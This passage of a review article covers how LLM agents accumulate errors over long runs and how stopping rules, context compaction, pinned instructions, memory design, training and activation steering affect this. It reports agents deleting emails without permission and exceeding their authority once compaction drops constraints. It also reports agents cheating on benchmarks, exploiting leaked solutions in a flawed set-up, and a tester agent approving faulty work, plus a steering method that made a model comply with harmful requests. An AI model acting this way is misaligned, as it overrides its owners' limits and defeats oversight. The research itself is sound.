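Zhang tried rules that use signals from the first answer to decide when to revise it. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% with no revision, 72.3% when it revised every answer and 86.0% when it revised selectively. On Corr2Cause, the selective rule kept Qwen3-Coder-30B at 56.1%, while revising every answer would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because some rules may have been tested on data used to choose them.

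### Stopping when the draft stops changing

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed cap on the number of rounds, which limits computation but doesn't depend on the text. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) tested an alternative that stops when the meaning of the draft stops changing. This rule stops once the embedding distance between successive drafts has stayed below 0.06 for two rounds. One Llama-3.1-8B agent wrote answers and another criticised them for six rounds, on 60 questions that required facts from several passages. Shrivastava then applied each stopping rule to the same drafts.

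The stopping rule ended revision after 3.9 rounds on average and used 38% fewer tokens than the full six rounds, with almost the same quality score. But keeping the first draft saved 86% of the tokens and scored slightly higher, though the difference could be chance. Revision did not improve these short answers, so any rule that stopped before the sixth round would have looked good. A rule that also used a judge model to score quality in every round used more than twice as many tokens as running all six rounds.

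Picking the best-scoring round for each question would have raised the score by 0.115, and none of the practical rules came close. Part of that gain probably comes from noise in the judge, which was also Llama-3.1-8B, because the highest of six noisy scores is above average even if all six drafts are equally good. Judge errors with a standard deviation of 0.09 would be enough to produce the whole gain.

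Shrivastava withdrew an earlier claim that the revision loop was a contraction, because nobody has shown that a language model's revisions have a Lipschitz constant below 1. Distances between drafts did shrink on average, but they shrank at every step in only about 5% of runs.

A draft may stop changing and still be wrong, like the stock list that always gave 34. The rule can also end the review too soon, because correcting one figure in a long report barely changes its embedding. An unchanged draft is a good reason to stop repeating the same kind of review, but the agent still needs an outside check before it treats the answer as correct.

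### Loops that may never stop

Some agents have no reliable stopping rule. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep calling models or tools without an effective limit. They confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects, or 0.7% of the projects, and the scan missed at least seven more. They examined code rather than runs, so these loops could continue indefinitely but don't necessarily do so.

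The most common kinds were retries without a limit (17), repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no maximum number of turns (14). In one project, a planner kept requesting a plan from the model until it could parse the reply. An assistant published by NVIDIA responded to an empty output by adding "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calling the model again, with no limit on retries.

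Most of these loops have an exit, but in many cases reaching it depends on what the model writes. If each call has a 50% chance of ending the loop, about one run in a million will go past 20 calls. If a malformed request makes the model fail in the same way 99% of the time, 37% of runs will go past 100 calls. The chance of leaving can also fall as the loop continues. In 19 of the 68 cases, every round added text to the context or other stored state, and a context full of failed replies may make another one more likely.

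A cap has to cover the whole feedback path. If the shop agent may make ten tool calls per attempt but can start a new attempt whenever the last one fails, the total number of calls is unlimited. A budget for the whole task, enforced by the harness, limits the total. When the agent reaches it, the harness should report that the task is unfinished, because the last draft before a cutoff isn't necessarily correct.

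## Controlling what the agent remembers

A review can correct only the errors it finds, but the harness can also remove undetected errors by leaving the text that contains them out of the next context. The choice of what to leave out is the easiest part of the loop for designers to change. They usually can't retrain the model or make suppliers deliver on time, but they can control what the model reads next with a few lines of code. However, such code doesn't distinguish errors from instructions, so a rule that deletes everything older than an hour would delete both the misread delivery note and the £200 limit.

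### Twenty turns and twenty summaries

If the context holds only the last 20 turns, an error drops out after 20 turns unless the agent has repeated it. If each copy has a 5% chance per turn of leading the agent to write another, the original has only a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of dropping out before the agent repeats it. A shorter window lowers the loop gain, as in the window model of self-conditioning.

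But the owner's spending limit leaves the window on the same schedule, so stronger damping also makes the agent forget its goal sooner.

Each time an agent summarizes its context, it may drop an instruction such as a spending limit. If each summary keeps the limit with probability 0.95, the limit survives 20 summaries with probability 0.36. For the limit to have a 95% chance of surviving all 20, each summary would have to keep it with probability 0.997. Once the limit is gone, later summaries can't restore it, because the model writes them from a context that no longer contains it.

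### Truncation

Truncation deletes the oldest turns. It reduces self-conditioning, as it did for Gemma3 12B on the running sum, and lets the loop recover from disturbances that persisted with Kaplanski's unlimited history. But it can delete anything the owner said only once.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured this danger in seven models. Each episode stated a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and continued with ordinary work. The harness then shortened the history, and the user asked for something the rule forbade. With the full history in context, no model broke a rule. After truncation, 38% of episodes ended in a violation, compared with 26% after an ordinary summary. When the harness cut the middle of the history and kept the oldest turn, no episodes ended in a violation.

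Keeping the oldest turn works only if the rule is in it. If the owner lowers the spending limit in week three, this kind of truncation will eventually delete the new limit and keep the old one.

An agent can manage with very little history if its instruction is permanent and it can observe the current situation. In *AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an agent runs a simulated vending business and bases every decision on a fixed instruction, the current state of the business and at most eight short summaries of recent steps. GLM 5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed all five simulated years, with average profits between $2,400 and $2,900, despite refunds, phishing and machine faults. There was no version with a longer history, so the results don't show whether forgetting helped.

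### A full reset with a written handover

A full reset removes copied habits and old mistakes, except those in the handover file. The evidence comes from engineering experience rather than experiments. Anthropic's engineers needed resets for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but not for Opus 4.5, so the right amount of forgetting depends on the model.

Anthropic's November 2025 harness handed the new agent a feature list, a progress file, a Git repository with the code's history and a start-up script, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer. The handover also recorded whether each feature passed its tests. Those test results are probably the safest part to inherit, because the new agent can rerun the tests. A progress note is only the previous agent's opinion, and it may be as wrong as the shop agent's note about candles.

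### Compaction keeps the work and loses the rules

Compaction removes detail gradually and lets the same agent continue. Agents often compact their context before the context window is full because models become less reliable as their input grows, which *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) calls context rot.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on tasks that take hours, such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program from its behaviour. They triggered compaction at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The threshold made little difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3-Codex, which is older and has a smaller context window, scored 0.38 on paper reproduction at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above.

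Most of the agent's progress was in files that it could read again. The rules weren't. In the program-rebuilding task, the first message forbade the agent to copy the original program or use the internet, and required an original implementation. Salle and colleagues counted how many of these three rules were missing from each summary:

| Compaction | Rules missing, out of 3 | Share of rules surviving | Survival if every compaction were like the first |
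|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 | 69% | 69% |
| 10th | 1.93 | 36% | 3% |
| 15th | 2.41 | 20% | 0.4% |
| 30th | 2.65 | 12% | 0.002% |

The summarising prompt had asked for constraints that should persist. After the heavy loss at the first compaction, survival averaged about 94% per compaction, close to the 0.95 in the invented example. But the averages combine models that differ greatly. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. The two GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest threshold, so they may account for most of the late summaries. Part of the rise could come from this change in the mix of models.

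Salle and colleagues found that the agents that cheated had begun before the first compaction, so losing rules during compaction can't explain why they started. Other experiments show that losing a rule causes violations. When Chen gave GLM-5.1 a summary that omitted a rule, it broke the rule 60% of the time. Adding the rule back to the summary stopped the violations. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents stayed within their authority when they had the full context or a shortened one that kept the constraints. When the shortened context omitted the constraints, agents exceeded their authority in 87% of runs. The researchers had chosen four domains that produced many violations, so the rate is probably lower in ordinary use.

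A summary can also change the goal. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent based on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30. This happened in 2 of the 25 sessions where the instruction survived compaction (8%) and 28 of the 75 where it didn't (37%). Restating the instruction in the next user message reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have occurred because some summaries had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them, so the restated instruction conflicted with the new goal.

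### How much a summary loses

Estimates of how many constraints survive summarising vary widely. Wang and colleagues inserted constraints into contexts of about 100,000 tokens, and the summarising methods they tested kept 17% of the constraints on average. Salle and colleagues took 269 constraints from 44 real coding sessions and found that 81% survived the next compaction.

Part of the gap comes from how Wang and colleagues built their contexts. Retention was worst in the chat contexts, which they made by joining about 128 separate conversations. A summariser could reasonably treat an instruction from the first conversation as no longer applicable. But even in coherent coding runs, with constraints present from the start, none of their methods kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. Most of the summarisers were small or mid-sized open models, which may explain much of the remaining gap.

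How much compaction loses also depends on the kind of instruction. In the real coding sessions, it lost 6% of the statements about what to build, 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. A later agent can often work out from the code which features the owner wanted, but seldom what the owner prohibited, so in state estimation terms the prohibitions are mostly unobservable from the environment.

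The length of the summary and the model that writes it also matter. When Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that still contained the rule fell from 88% to 23%. Chen then had three models act on each other's summaries and concluded that violations depend on the summariser and not on the agent. The summariser's effect is well supported. Agents that read GLM-5.1's summaries broke the rule in 7 to 13% of episodes, and those that read DeepSeek-V4-Flash's in 33 to 93%. But the agent also matters, because when both read DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule 93% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 33%.

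Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each compaction as a safeguard, but found no improvement in task scores. GPT-5.3-Codex's score on paper reproduction fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. They didn't report whether saving the history preserved the rules. An agent that doesn't know a rule is missing has little reason to search for it, which also limits how much Anthropic's complete log can help by itself.

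Compaction can create a limit cycle. If the summary omits a failed query, the agent may run it again, fill its context and compact again. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, reports that some compacted runs looped and compaction shrank the prompts without lowering the total cost. Giving the agents a written guide to what the data meant kept compacted runs from looping.

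### Pinned instructions

The harness pins an instruction by storing it word for word and reinserting it after every compaction. This takes the instruction out of the feedback path, so the agent's summaries can no longer degrade it. In Chen's experiment, pinning eliminated violations in all seven models and added only about 47 tokens. It still worked when the harness pinned 15 irrelevant rules alongside the relevant one. Pinning didn't make the agents overcautious, either. They completed 99% of permitted actions with the rule pinned and 90% with the rule in an ordinary full context.

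Constraints have to be identified before the harness can pin them. Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to copy any lasting constraint from each user message to a separate list, which the harness attached to every summary. The list captured 90 to 95% of the constraints. Compliance rose from about 54% to between 93 and 96% on a two-choice test where guessing would score 50%. Asking the summariser itself to preserve constraints worked less well and kept fewer than 40% of them in the chat contexts.

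The list has an advantage regardless of how good the small model is, because each constraint passes through a model only once and the harness copies it from then on. If the model records a constraint with probability 0.9, the constraint still has a 0.9 chance of being on the list after 20 compactions, while one that has to survive 20 rewrites, each with probability 0.95, has a 0.36 chance of remaining.

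Pinning can destabilise the loop by making the wrong text permanent. If the owner raises the limit to £300 and the harness never removes old entries from its list, the agent will read both limits at every step. If the agent can add to the list itself, a note such as "candles run short" could last as long as the owner's instructions. Pinning also doesn't help models that can recite a constraint and still break it, as several did in Kruthof's test.

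### YC-Bench: a 20-turn window and a scratchpad

Notes let the agent choose what to keep. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the agent runs a simulated start-up for a year, starting with $200,000. It chooses contracts, assigns eight employees to them and pays their rising salaries. About a third of the clients are bad. Once the agent accepts a contract from one of them, the simulator at least triples the work, which makes the deadline almost impossible to meet. The context holds only the last 20 turns, but the agent can write to a scratchpad that the harness includes in the system prompt at every turn.

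Twelve models had three runs each. These are the three most successful and three weaker ones that the researchers analysed in detail:

| Model | Average final funds | Bankrupt runs | Notes written per 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.27 million | 0 of 3 | 5.6 |
| GLM-5 | $1.21 million | 0 of 3 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | over $1 million | 0 of 3 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | 0 of 3 | 0.2 |
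| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $103,000 | 2 of 3 | 4.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | $14,000 | 2 of 3 | 0.4 |

Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote its scratchpad about 34 times per run. In the first ten turns it mostly recorded how long work really took. By turn 20 it had a rule to do one task at a time, and by turn 25 it had a blacklist of clients. After that it tracked its success rate with each client. From this it could tell where to build trust and so earn easier and better-paid work. In its weakest run it still accepted a contract from a client on its blacklist.

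In two-thirds of all runs, the agent never noted a client to avoid in its scratchpad. Gemini 3 Flash wrote roughly two notes per run and accepted 12 contracts from bad clients, and all 12 contracts failed. It survived by completing enough other work.

Some weak runs had good notes. On turn 7 of one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down a correct formula for checking whether a task could meet its deadline, along with a rule to do one task at a time. On turn 8 it accepted four tasks without inspecting any. It later stopped updating its notes, which still showed a balance of $152,000 when the company was $3,000 in debt. Grok 4.20 noted that it had enough money left for a month, then took a contract from a client it had never succeeded with.

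Sonnet may have lapsed because its system prompt contained both its own rule against running several tasks at once and the benchmark's instruction to do so when possible.

He and colleagues call scratchpad use the strongest predictor of success, but this is a correlation across 12 models, and Sonnet took notes more often than GLM-5 did. They don't report a run without the scratchpad, which would show what the notes contributed. The agents also had a command that listed past successes and failures for each client, so they could look up the evidence against bad clients even after it had left the context window. An agent without a blacklist had therefore failed either to check this record or to act on it, and forgetting was only part of the problem.

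The researchers also tried windows of 20 to 50 turns with four models. Three earned the most with 30 turns and GPT-5.4 with 20, and all four did worse with longer windows than that. The trade-off between old errors and useful history predicts a best length somewhere in the middle, but there were only three runs per setting. The immediate cause of GPT-5.4's decline was that it issued fewer commands per turn with the longer window.

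### Notes that collapse when the model rewrites them

An agent that rewrites its whole notebook at every update can lose nearly all of it in a single step. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case on AppWorld, a test in which agents operate everyday apps through code. After 60 updates, the notebook had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notebook to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the model reached with no notebook at all. This is a single case, so it can't show how often such collapses happen. But an average survival rate would not predict this sudden loss, which differs from the gradual loss in the summary arithmetic.

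One method stores the agent's notes as numbered items. The model proposes a few additions or corrections, and an ordinary program merges them into the existing list. Each item also has counters for how often it helped or misled the agent. Making only a few changes at a time is a form of rate limit, which in control engineering restricts how far a controller can move its output in one step. Across agent tasks, mostly with DeepSeek-V3.1, the method scored 10.6% higher than the alternatives on average. A rate limit slows the removal of bad notes as well as good ones, so the accuracy of the notes depends on whether the counters reflect real results.

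### Errors spread through stored experience

Some agents store whole episodes and retrieve similar ones as examples for new tasks. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that the more a new task resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent copies the stored answer. This closes a slow loop, since a wrong answer can become the example for the next one. Their experiments, mostly with GPT-4o-mini, compared ways of deciding what to store:

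| What the agent stores | Health-record queries | Driving | Network intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new; fixed starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every episode | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Episodes that a model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Episodes that match the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than learning nothing, clearly so on the first two tasks. The last row shows how well memory can work with a nearly perfect filter, which a deployed agent rarely has. Whether deletion helps also depends on the filter. Xiong and colleagues deleted stored records that had led to poor results. When they judged results by the right answers, deletion raised accuracy on the health records task from 38.9% to 42.7%. When a model judged the results, deletion lowered accuracy on the network intrusion task from 60.7% to 53.1%.

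Deleting a bad rule may not remove its effects. Suppose the shop agent deletes "candles run short, order early" but keeps the records of the orders it placed because of that rule. When it next looks for patterns in its records, it sees frequent candle orders and may well write the rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. Their evidence for it is a correlation between earlier and later rules.

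In one tested remedy, the agent keeps records of what happened, derives advice from them for the task at hand and discards the advice afterwards. Llama-4-Scout completed 54.7% of ALFWorld's household tasks this way, but 26.7% when it stored the advice for reuse, which was no better than the 29.3% it completed with no memory. For Qwen3-Coder-Next the difference was much smaller, 96.0% when it discarded the advice and 92.7% when it stored it. Discarding the advice removes the most direct way for an error to carry over to later tasks, though the records of what the agent did under bad advice remain.

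Correct memories don't always help. Cheng and colleagues let five models keep the solutions to six earlier mystery puzzles while they worked on a seventh. Only Qwen 3.6 Plus clearly improved, by 12.6 points out of 100.

### Separate agents with fresh contexts

Designers can also divide the work among several agents, each with its own context. A checking agent that never sees the worker's reasoning can't be influenced by it, and a worker's failed attempts don't fill the other agents' contexts. But anything passed between agents is another handover, and an error in a shared plan reaches all of them.

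Anthropic's post on harness design, which also reports engineering experience, describes a system in which one agent plans an application, a second builds it and a third tests it. The agents communicate through files. The engineers told the planner to leave out technical detail, because a mistake there would have spread through everything built on it. When asked for a program for making video games, a single agent produced a program in which the game didn't respond to the controls. The three agents produced a playable game, but at more than 20 times the cost. This comparison can't show how much giving each agent its own context contributed, because each setup was run only once and the budgets were so different.

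The tester needed a lot of adjustment. In early runs it found real faults, then argued against its own findings and approved the work. *Same Context, Different Agents* found a similar problem by experiment. Dividing the work helped agents that otherwise answered without looking at the data, because it forced them to produce evidence. But the strongest agents were more at risk, because they expressed less doubt when they worked in a group and approved wrong answers. Agents that run on the same model also share its blind spots, even with fresh contexts.

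## Training and steering models to recover from their own errors

A harness can limit what a model reads, but an agent always works from some history, and part of that history will be wrong. Developers can also make the model less vulnerable to these errors by training it to recover from them or by adjusting its internal activations while it runs. Both approaches aim to lower k, the effect of past errors on new ones in the share model of self-conditioning.

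### Little practice with bad histories

Reinforcement learning exposes a model to its own mistakes, unlike training on human text. But developers usually start each training task from an empty context (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, *No Reset*, 2026), so mistakes have little time to accumulate.

Suppose the shop agent makes an error in 2% of steps and trains on ten-step tasks. Fewer than one training task in a thousand will end with three or more errors in the context. In a 400-step working run, the agent makes eight errors on average, so it spends most of the run in situations that its training hardly covered.

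The obvious remedy is to start training from histories that contain errors and reward the model for what it does next. If an earlier step recorded the wrong stock count, for example, the model earns a reward for recounting the shelf but not for copying the wrong figure. These histories can come from the model's own runs, or developers can insert errors deliberately. Inserting errors takes less work, but it may train the model to recover from mistakes it rarely makes itself.

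### The same wrong answer, up to five times

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, measured how much damage a bad context does in ten models on ten tasks. They put an answer in the context, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply, and asked the question again. Nobody told the model whether the answer was right. These are the accuracies on 43 spatial reasoning problems:

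| Model | No error | Own wrong answer, twice | User suggests a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46% | 17% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85% | 79% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 38% | 41% |

The average loss is 38% of the original accuracy, or about 21 percentage points. On programming problems that each model had already failed once, the loss averaged 40%.

Accuracy fell further when the context contained more copies of a wrong answer. The researchers tested three small models on six multiple-choice tests with one to five copies. Qwen3-4B's average accuracy fell from 65% without errors to 59% after one copy and 49% after five, and Gemma-2-2B's fell from 41% to 24% and then 16%. The share of errors can't explain the further decline, because all the earlier answers were wrong in every context that contained copies. But the context repeated one wrong answer to one question, which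 is closer to a repetition loop than to different errors on new steps. When seven small models answered wrongly after ten copies, they chose the repeated answer 75 to 99% of the time, although the researchers had picked it at random from the wrong options.

Correct copied answers narrowed the models' choices as much as wrong ones. Nam and colleagues measured the spread of 50 answers over four options in bits, from 0 (always the same option) to 2 (all equally often). For Qwen3-4B, the spread fell from 0.78 to 0.15 after two copies of an answer, whether that answer was right or wrong.

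Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted each of five programming problems 50 times and wrote between 3 and 45 different programs per problem. When the context first showed a sample solution five times, it wrote the same program in all 50 attempts for three of the problems. The multiple-choice result is clearer evidence, because two of the five supposedly correct sample programs wouldn't run as printed. Repeating a correct answer is also reasonable, and is mode collapse only if the user wanted alternatives.

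### Training on planted errors

Nam and colleagues then trained Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B, which have 2 to 4 billion parameters. One version of each received ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward for every right answer. Another received the same training with wrong answers planted in the prompts. On tests with planted errors, the second version scored 43% higher on average than the first when the errors appeared as the model's own replies, and 60% higher when they came from the user.

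These are relative gains, and they vary widely. When its own earlier replies contained errors, Gemma scored 63% on social reasoning, compared with 25% after ordinary training, while Qwen3-4B gained nothing on the science and general knowledge tests. One low baseline also inflates the 60% figure. Ordinary training had cut Qwen2.5-3B's score from 72% to 14% on science questions that included a user's error. Without that model's science and general knowledge results, the gain would be about 46%.

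Most of the benefit disappeared when the models made the mistakes themselves. Each model attempted a question three times without feedback, with its earlier attempts in the context. Training on planted errors beat ordinary training by no more than two percentage points in five of six comparisons. The exception was Gemma on graduate-level science questions, which scored 35% after training on planted errors and 27% after ordinary training. Nam and colleagues suggest that a model which makes its own mistake may be unable to solve the problem, even if it avoids copying its earlier answer.

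Gemma's scores also suggest that it didn't learn to ignore its history. After training, it answered 34% of the graduate-level questions correctly with three copies of a wrong answer in the context, but only 14% with a clean context. A model that ignored the planted answers would score the same in both cases. Gemma may have learned to avoid whatever answer it was shown, since choosing at random among the three remaining options would give 33%. Avoiding the shown answer helps only if that answer is wrong, as the planted ones always were.

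### Forty tasks without a reset

Froger and colleagues tested what happens when history builds up naturally. They ran tasks from two existing benchmarks in continuous sessions and compared each result with the same task in a fresh session. In GAIA2, an agent handles up to 20 requests on a simulated smartphone. In SWE-Bench Pro, it fixes up to 40 issues in one software project. The harness restored the correct version of the code before each issue, so a bad patch couldn't damage later work directly, but the conversation and the agent's own files remained.

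In continuous sessions, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within about three points of their fresh-session scores, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost five to six points on every set of tasks. GPT-5.4 also became less consistent. It solved about 54% of the programming issues in both settings, but the share it solved in all three runs fell from 44.5% to 36.9%. Each run in a continuous session reaches the same issue with a different history, so we'd expect some extra variation if history affects the outcome.

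All three models also did less work per task, producing 20 to 60% fewer output tokens. On the smartphone tasks, the drop began with the second task, long before the context was full. Some of the reduction was justified, because an agent that already knows a program doesn't need to read it again. But one agent wrote a script that stopped after downloading 130 contacts, and it reused the script with the same limit in later tasks. Runs using scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 87% for runs using scripts that checked whether they had retrieved everything. The tasks may also have differed, so the limit may not explain the whole gap.

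Increasing the context window from 200,000 to a million tokens didn't help. With the larger window, the three models scored 4 to 15 points lower on the programming issues than in fresh sessions.

### Training from the middle of a session

Froger and colleagues then trained Muse Glimmer-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model, on sessions already in progress. The untrained model first worked through smartphone tasks until it had built up about 100,000 tokens of history. It failed roughly three-quarters of those tasks. The researchers froze this history and trained the model on the next six tasks. The reward for each task was

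```
0.85 · (result on this task) + 0.15 · (average result on the later tasks)
```

so leaving a misleading file behind could lower it. To find out which parts of the method mattered, they trained other versions on the same 9,600 tasks without the frozen history, without the sequence of six, or without either. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in fresh sessions and in continuous ones:

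| Training | Phone, search: fresh / continuous | Phone, actions: fresh / continuous | Programming: fresh / continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 / 87.9 | 86.1 / 84.4 | 45.8 / 25.6 |
| Single tasks | 92.1 / 87.9 | 88.6 / 82.1 | 46.3 / 24.4 |
| Single tasks after a frozen history | 92.8 / 92.1 | 86.3 / 85.1 | 47.6 / 41.3 |
| Six tasks, no frozen history | 92.8 / 90.1 | 88.2 / 85.1 | 47.6 / 36.9 |
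| Six tasks after a frozen history | 92.8 / 92.5 | 87.2 / 86.3 | 48.0 / 42.0 |

Training on single tasks did not improve performance in continuous sessions. The frozen history produced the largest gain, raising the programming score from 25.6% to 41.3%. Adding the sequence of six tasks raised the score only to 42.0%, a further increase well within the margin of error, but it reduced output tokens by 21 to 41% across the three sets of tasks.

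This fits the idea that models need practice with bad histories. However, the frozen histories were also long, and many contained summaries from compaction, so the model was practising with those too. Training on equally long histories of successful work would show how much the errors contributed.

The gains on the smartphone tasks are small enough to be due to chance. The programming result is more convincing because the training included no programming and used a different harness. In continuous sessions, the trained model spent 2.7 turns per issue on running tests, up from 1.1, but still wrote less than half as much as in fresh sessions. Some skill also carried over to MemoryArena, where later sessions depend on earlier ones. Success on its formal physics problems rose from 35% to 55%, while training on single tasks lowered it to 25%. All of these results come from one model, whose success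 rate on programming issues was still six points lower in continuous sessions than in fresh ones.

### Feedback inside the model

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, without changing its weights. Researchers look for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a property such as toxicity, usually by subtracting the average activations on one set of texts from those on another. Adding a fixed multiple of this direction to the activations is open-loop control, because the adjustment is the same whether or not the text needs correcting.

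A feedback controller measures the activations and calculates the error e, the gap between the target and the measurement. The standard design in industry is the PID controller, which combines three corrections:

```
u(k) = Kp · e(k) + Ki · (sum of earlier errors) + Kd · (e(k) − e(k−1))
```

The first term is proportional to the current error. On its own, it usually leaves an offset when something keeps pushing the system. In the scalar loop with a gain of 0.9 and a steady push of 1, x settles at 10. Adding a controller that removes 0.4x at every step lowers the gain to 0.5, and x settles at 2. x can't settle at zero because the correction would then be zero, and the push would move x away. The second term is integral action, as in the repetition penalty that keeps growing, and it removes the offset but can overshoot. The third, derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and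 reduces the overshoot.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PID Control-Based Self-Healing to Improve the Robustness of Large Language Models*, placed PID controllers at the layers of a language model to protect it against small changes in its input. The controllers measured how far the activations were from those typical of the training data and pushed them back. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, showed that several common steering methods amount to proportional control, and they added integral and derivative terms. This reduced toxic continuations by Llama3-8B from 5.8% to 0.7%, compared with 1.2% for the best proportional version. The same method also made Llama3.1-8B comply with 95% of a set of harmful requests, so its safety depends on the behavior it is used to produce.

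In both methods, k counts layers rather than an agent's turns. Nguyen and colleagues also calculate the corrections in advance from average activations, so the corrections don't depend on the answer in progress. They prove input-to-state stability across a model's few dozen layers, but this doesn't establish whether an agent will be stable after 400 steps. Their language experiments tested only single answers.

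Other researchers correct the activations while the model is running. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) considers language models that refine a whole text over several passes, and proves under simplifying assumptions that a constant steering strength can't always work for every example. If one text needs a strength of 5 and another becomes incoherent above 4, any constant strength will fail on at least one of them. For robots, *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) measures the error at each time step, because constant steering often prevents the robot from completing its task.

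### Holding the default persona steady

A chat model normally plays a helpful assistant, but it can drift into other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared the activations of three open models in their default character with those of the same models playing 275 other roles. They used the average difference as a direction that measures how assistant-like a model is. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to their default when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. When the researchers steered Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 27B far away from the assistant along this direction, the models wrote mystical, poetic prose, similar to Claude's blissful conversations with itself.

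The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in a model's position. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends more on this message than on the model's previous position. If so, the model's own feedback loop has low gain, and drift continues mainly because the user keeps sending messages that cause it.

To limit drift, they set a minimum value τ for the position p along this direction:

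```
correction = max(τ − p, 0)
```

The method raises any position below the minimum, τ, to τ and leaves the rest unchanged. This is proportional feedback that can act at every token. In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, it cut harmful answers to role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four ability tests. The researchers chose the settings using these same tests, so the figure may be somewhat optimistic.

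They tested longer conversations only in a few case studies, where they replayed the same user messages to the corrected model. Its answers were safer, for example when a user hinted at suicide. But the user might have written something different after a more careful answer, and a replay leaves out that feedback.

### 8,464 steps of a storm

The longest test of steering comes from an art installation. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (Wei, Cayley and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.2-3B continued a sea story from its own output for up to 8,464 steps of about 150 tokens each. The storm's target intensity rose and fell as in Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon*. At each step, the model wrote several candidate passages with different amounts of steering. A probe, a simple linear model that reads the activations, then selected the candidate closest to the target.

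The probe's intensity scores correlated with the target at 0.96 when the probe guided the steering and at 0.80 when it did not. The probe was scoring passages it had helped to steer, but the artist's ratings of shuffled passages also matched the target well (0.88, compared with 0.29 when the model had only written instructions). However, steering increased the share of passages that a judge model rated as degenerate, from 50% without steering to 58% for steering with the probe and 65% for steering without it.

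Wei and colleagues also measured recovery. The next passage was clean 82% of the time after ten clean passages, but only 28% of the time after ten degenerate ones. In the share model, these figures give e₀ = 0.18 and k = 0.54, so degeneration should settle at 0.18 / (1 − 0.54), or about 39% of passages. This is reasonably close to the 50% in the unsteered runs, given that the estimate assumes a straight line between two points.

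Constantly steering the model away from degeneration had no detectable effect, but using a second probe to detect degenerate passages and then regenerating them did help. In runs with a context of 100 passages, rejecting the flagged candidates cut degeneration by a factor of two to three, and the benefit lasted to the end of the longest runs. However, the story then followed the storm less closely, and the correlation fell from 0.96 to 0.79 in runs of 529 steps. The model was small and had no tools or practical task, so it's hard to know whether the method would work for a coding agent.

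### When the history is right

A model that discounts its own history may also discount valid evidence in it. Suppose the shop agent answers 60% of stock questions correctly without its notes. Copying notes that are right 90% of the time would raise its accuracy by 30 percentage points, while copying notes that are right only 30% of the time would lower it by the same amount. How much the agent should rely on its notes therefore depends on how accurate they are, and a model trained only on false notes will learn to rely on notes too little.

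Froger and colleagues trained the model on sessions that contained both successes and failures, so it could get more reward by telling them apart. After training, the model ran more tests but still saved effort by reusing information it already had. This is encouraging because it looks more like checking the history than ignoring it.

Agents that learn from their session history can also learn to exploit flaws in the set-up. In a pilot run with a faulty set-up, agents in continuous sessions found the official solutions in the project's hidden history and were solving every issue by the third task. The exploit never appeared in separate sessions, where each reset erased anything the agent had discovered. Rewarding an agent for its results later in the session could reinforce this kind of shortcut as well as honest learning.

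To test whether a trained model rejects its history too often, developers could give it correct notes in half of the trials and false notes in the other half, with no clues in the wording about which are correct. A good model would check the notes where it can and keep most of the benefit of the correct ones. If the model does worse with correct notes than it did before training, it has probably learned to reject its history whether or not that history is true.
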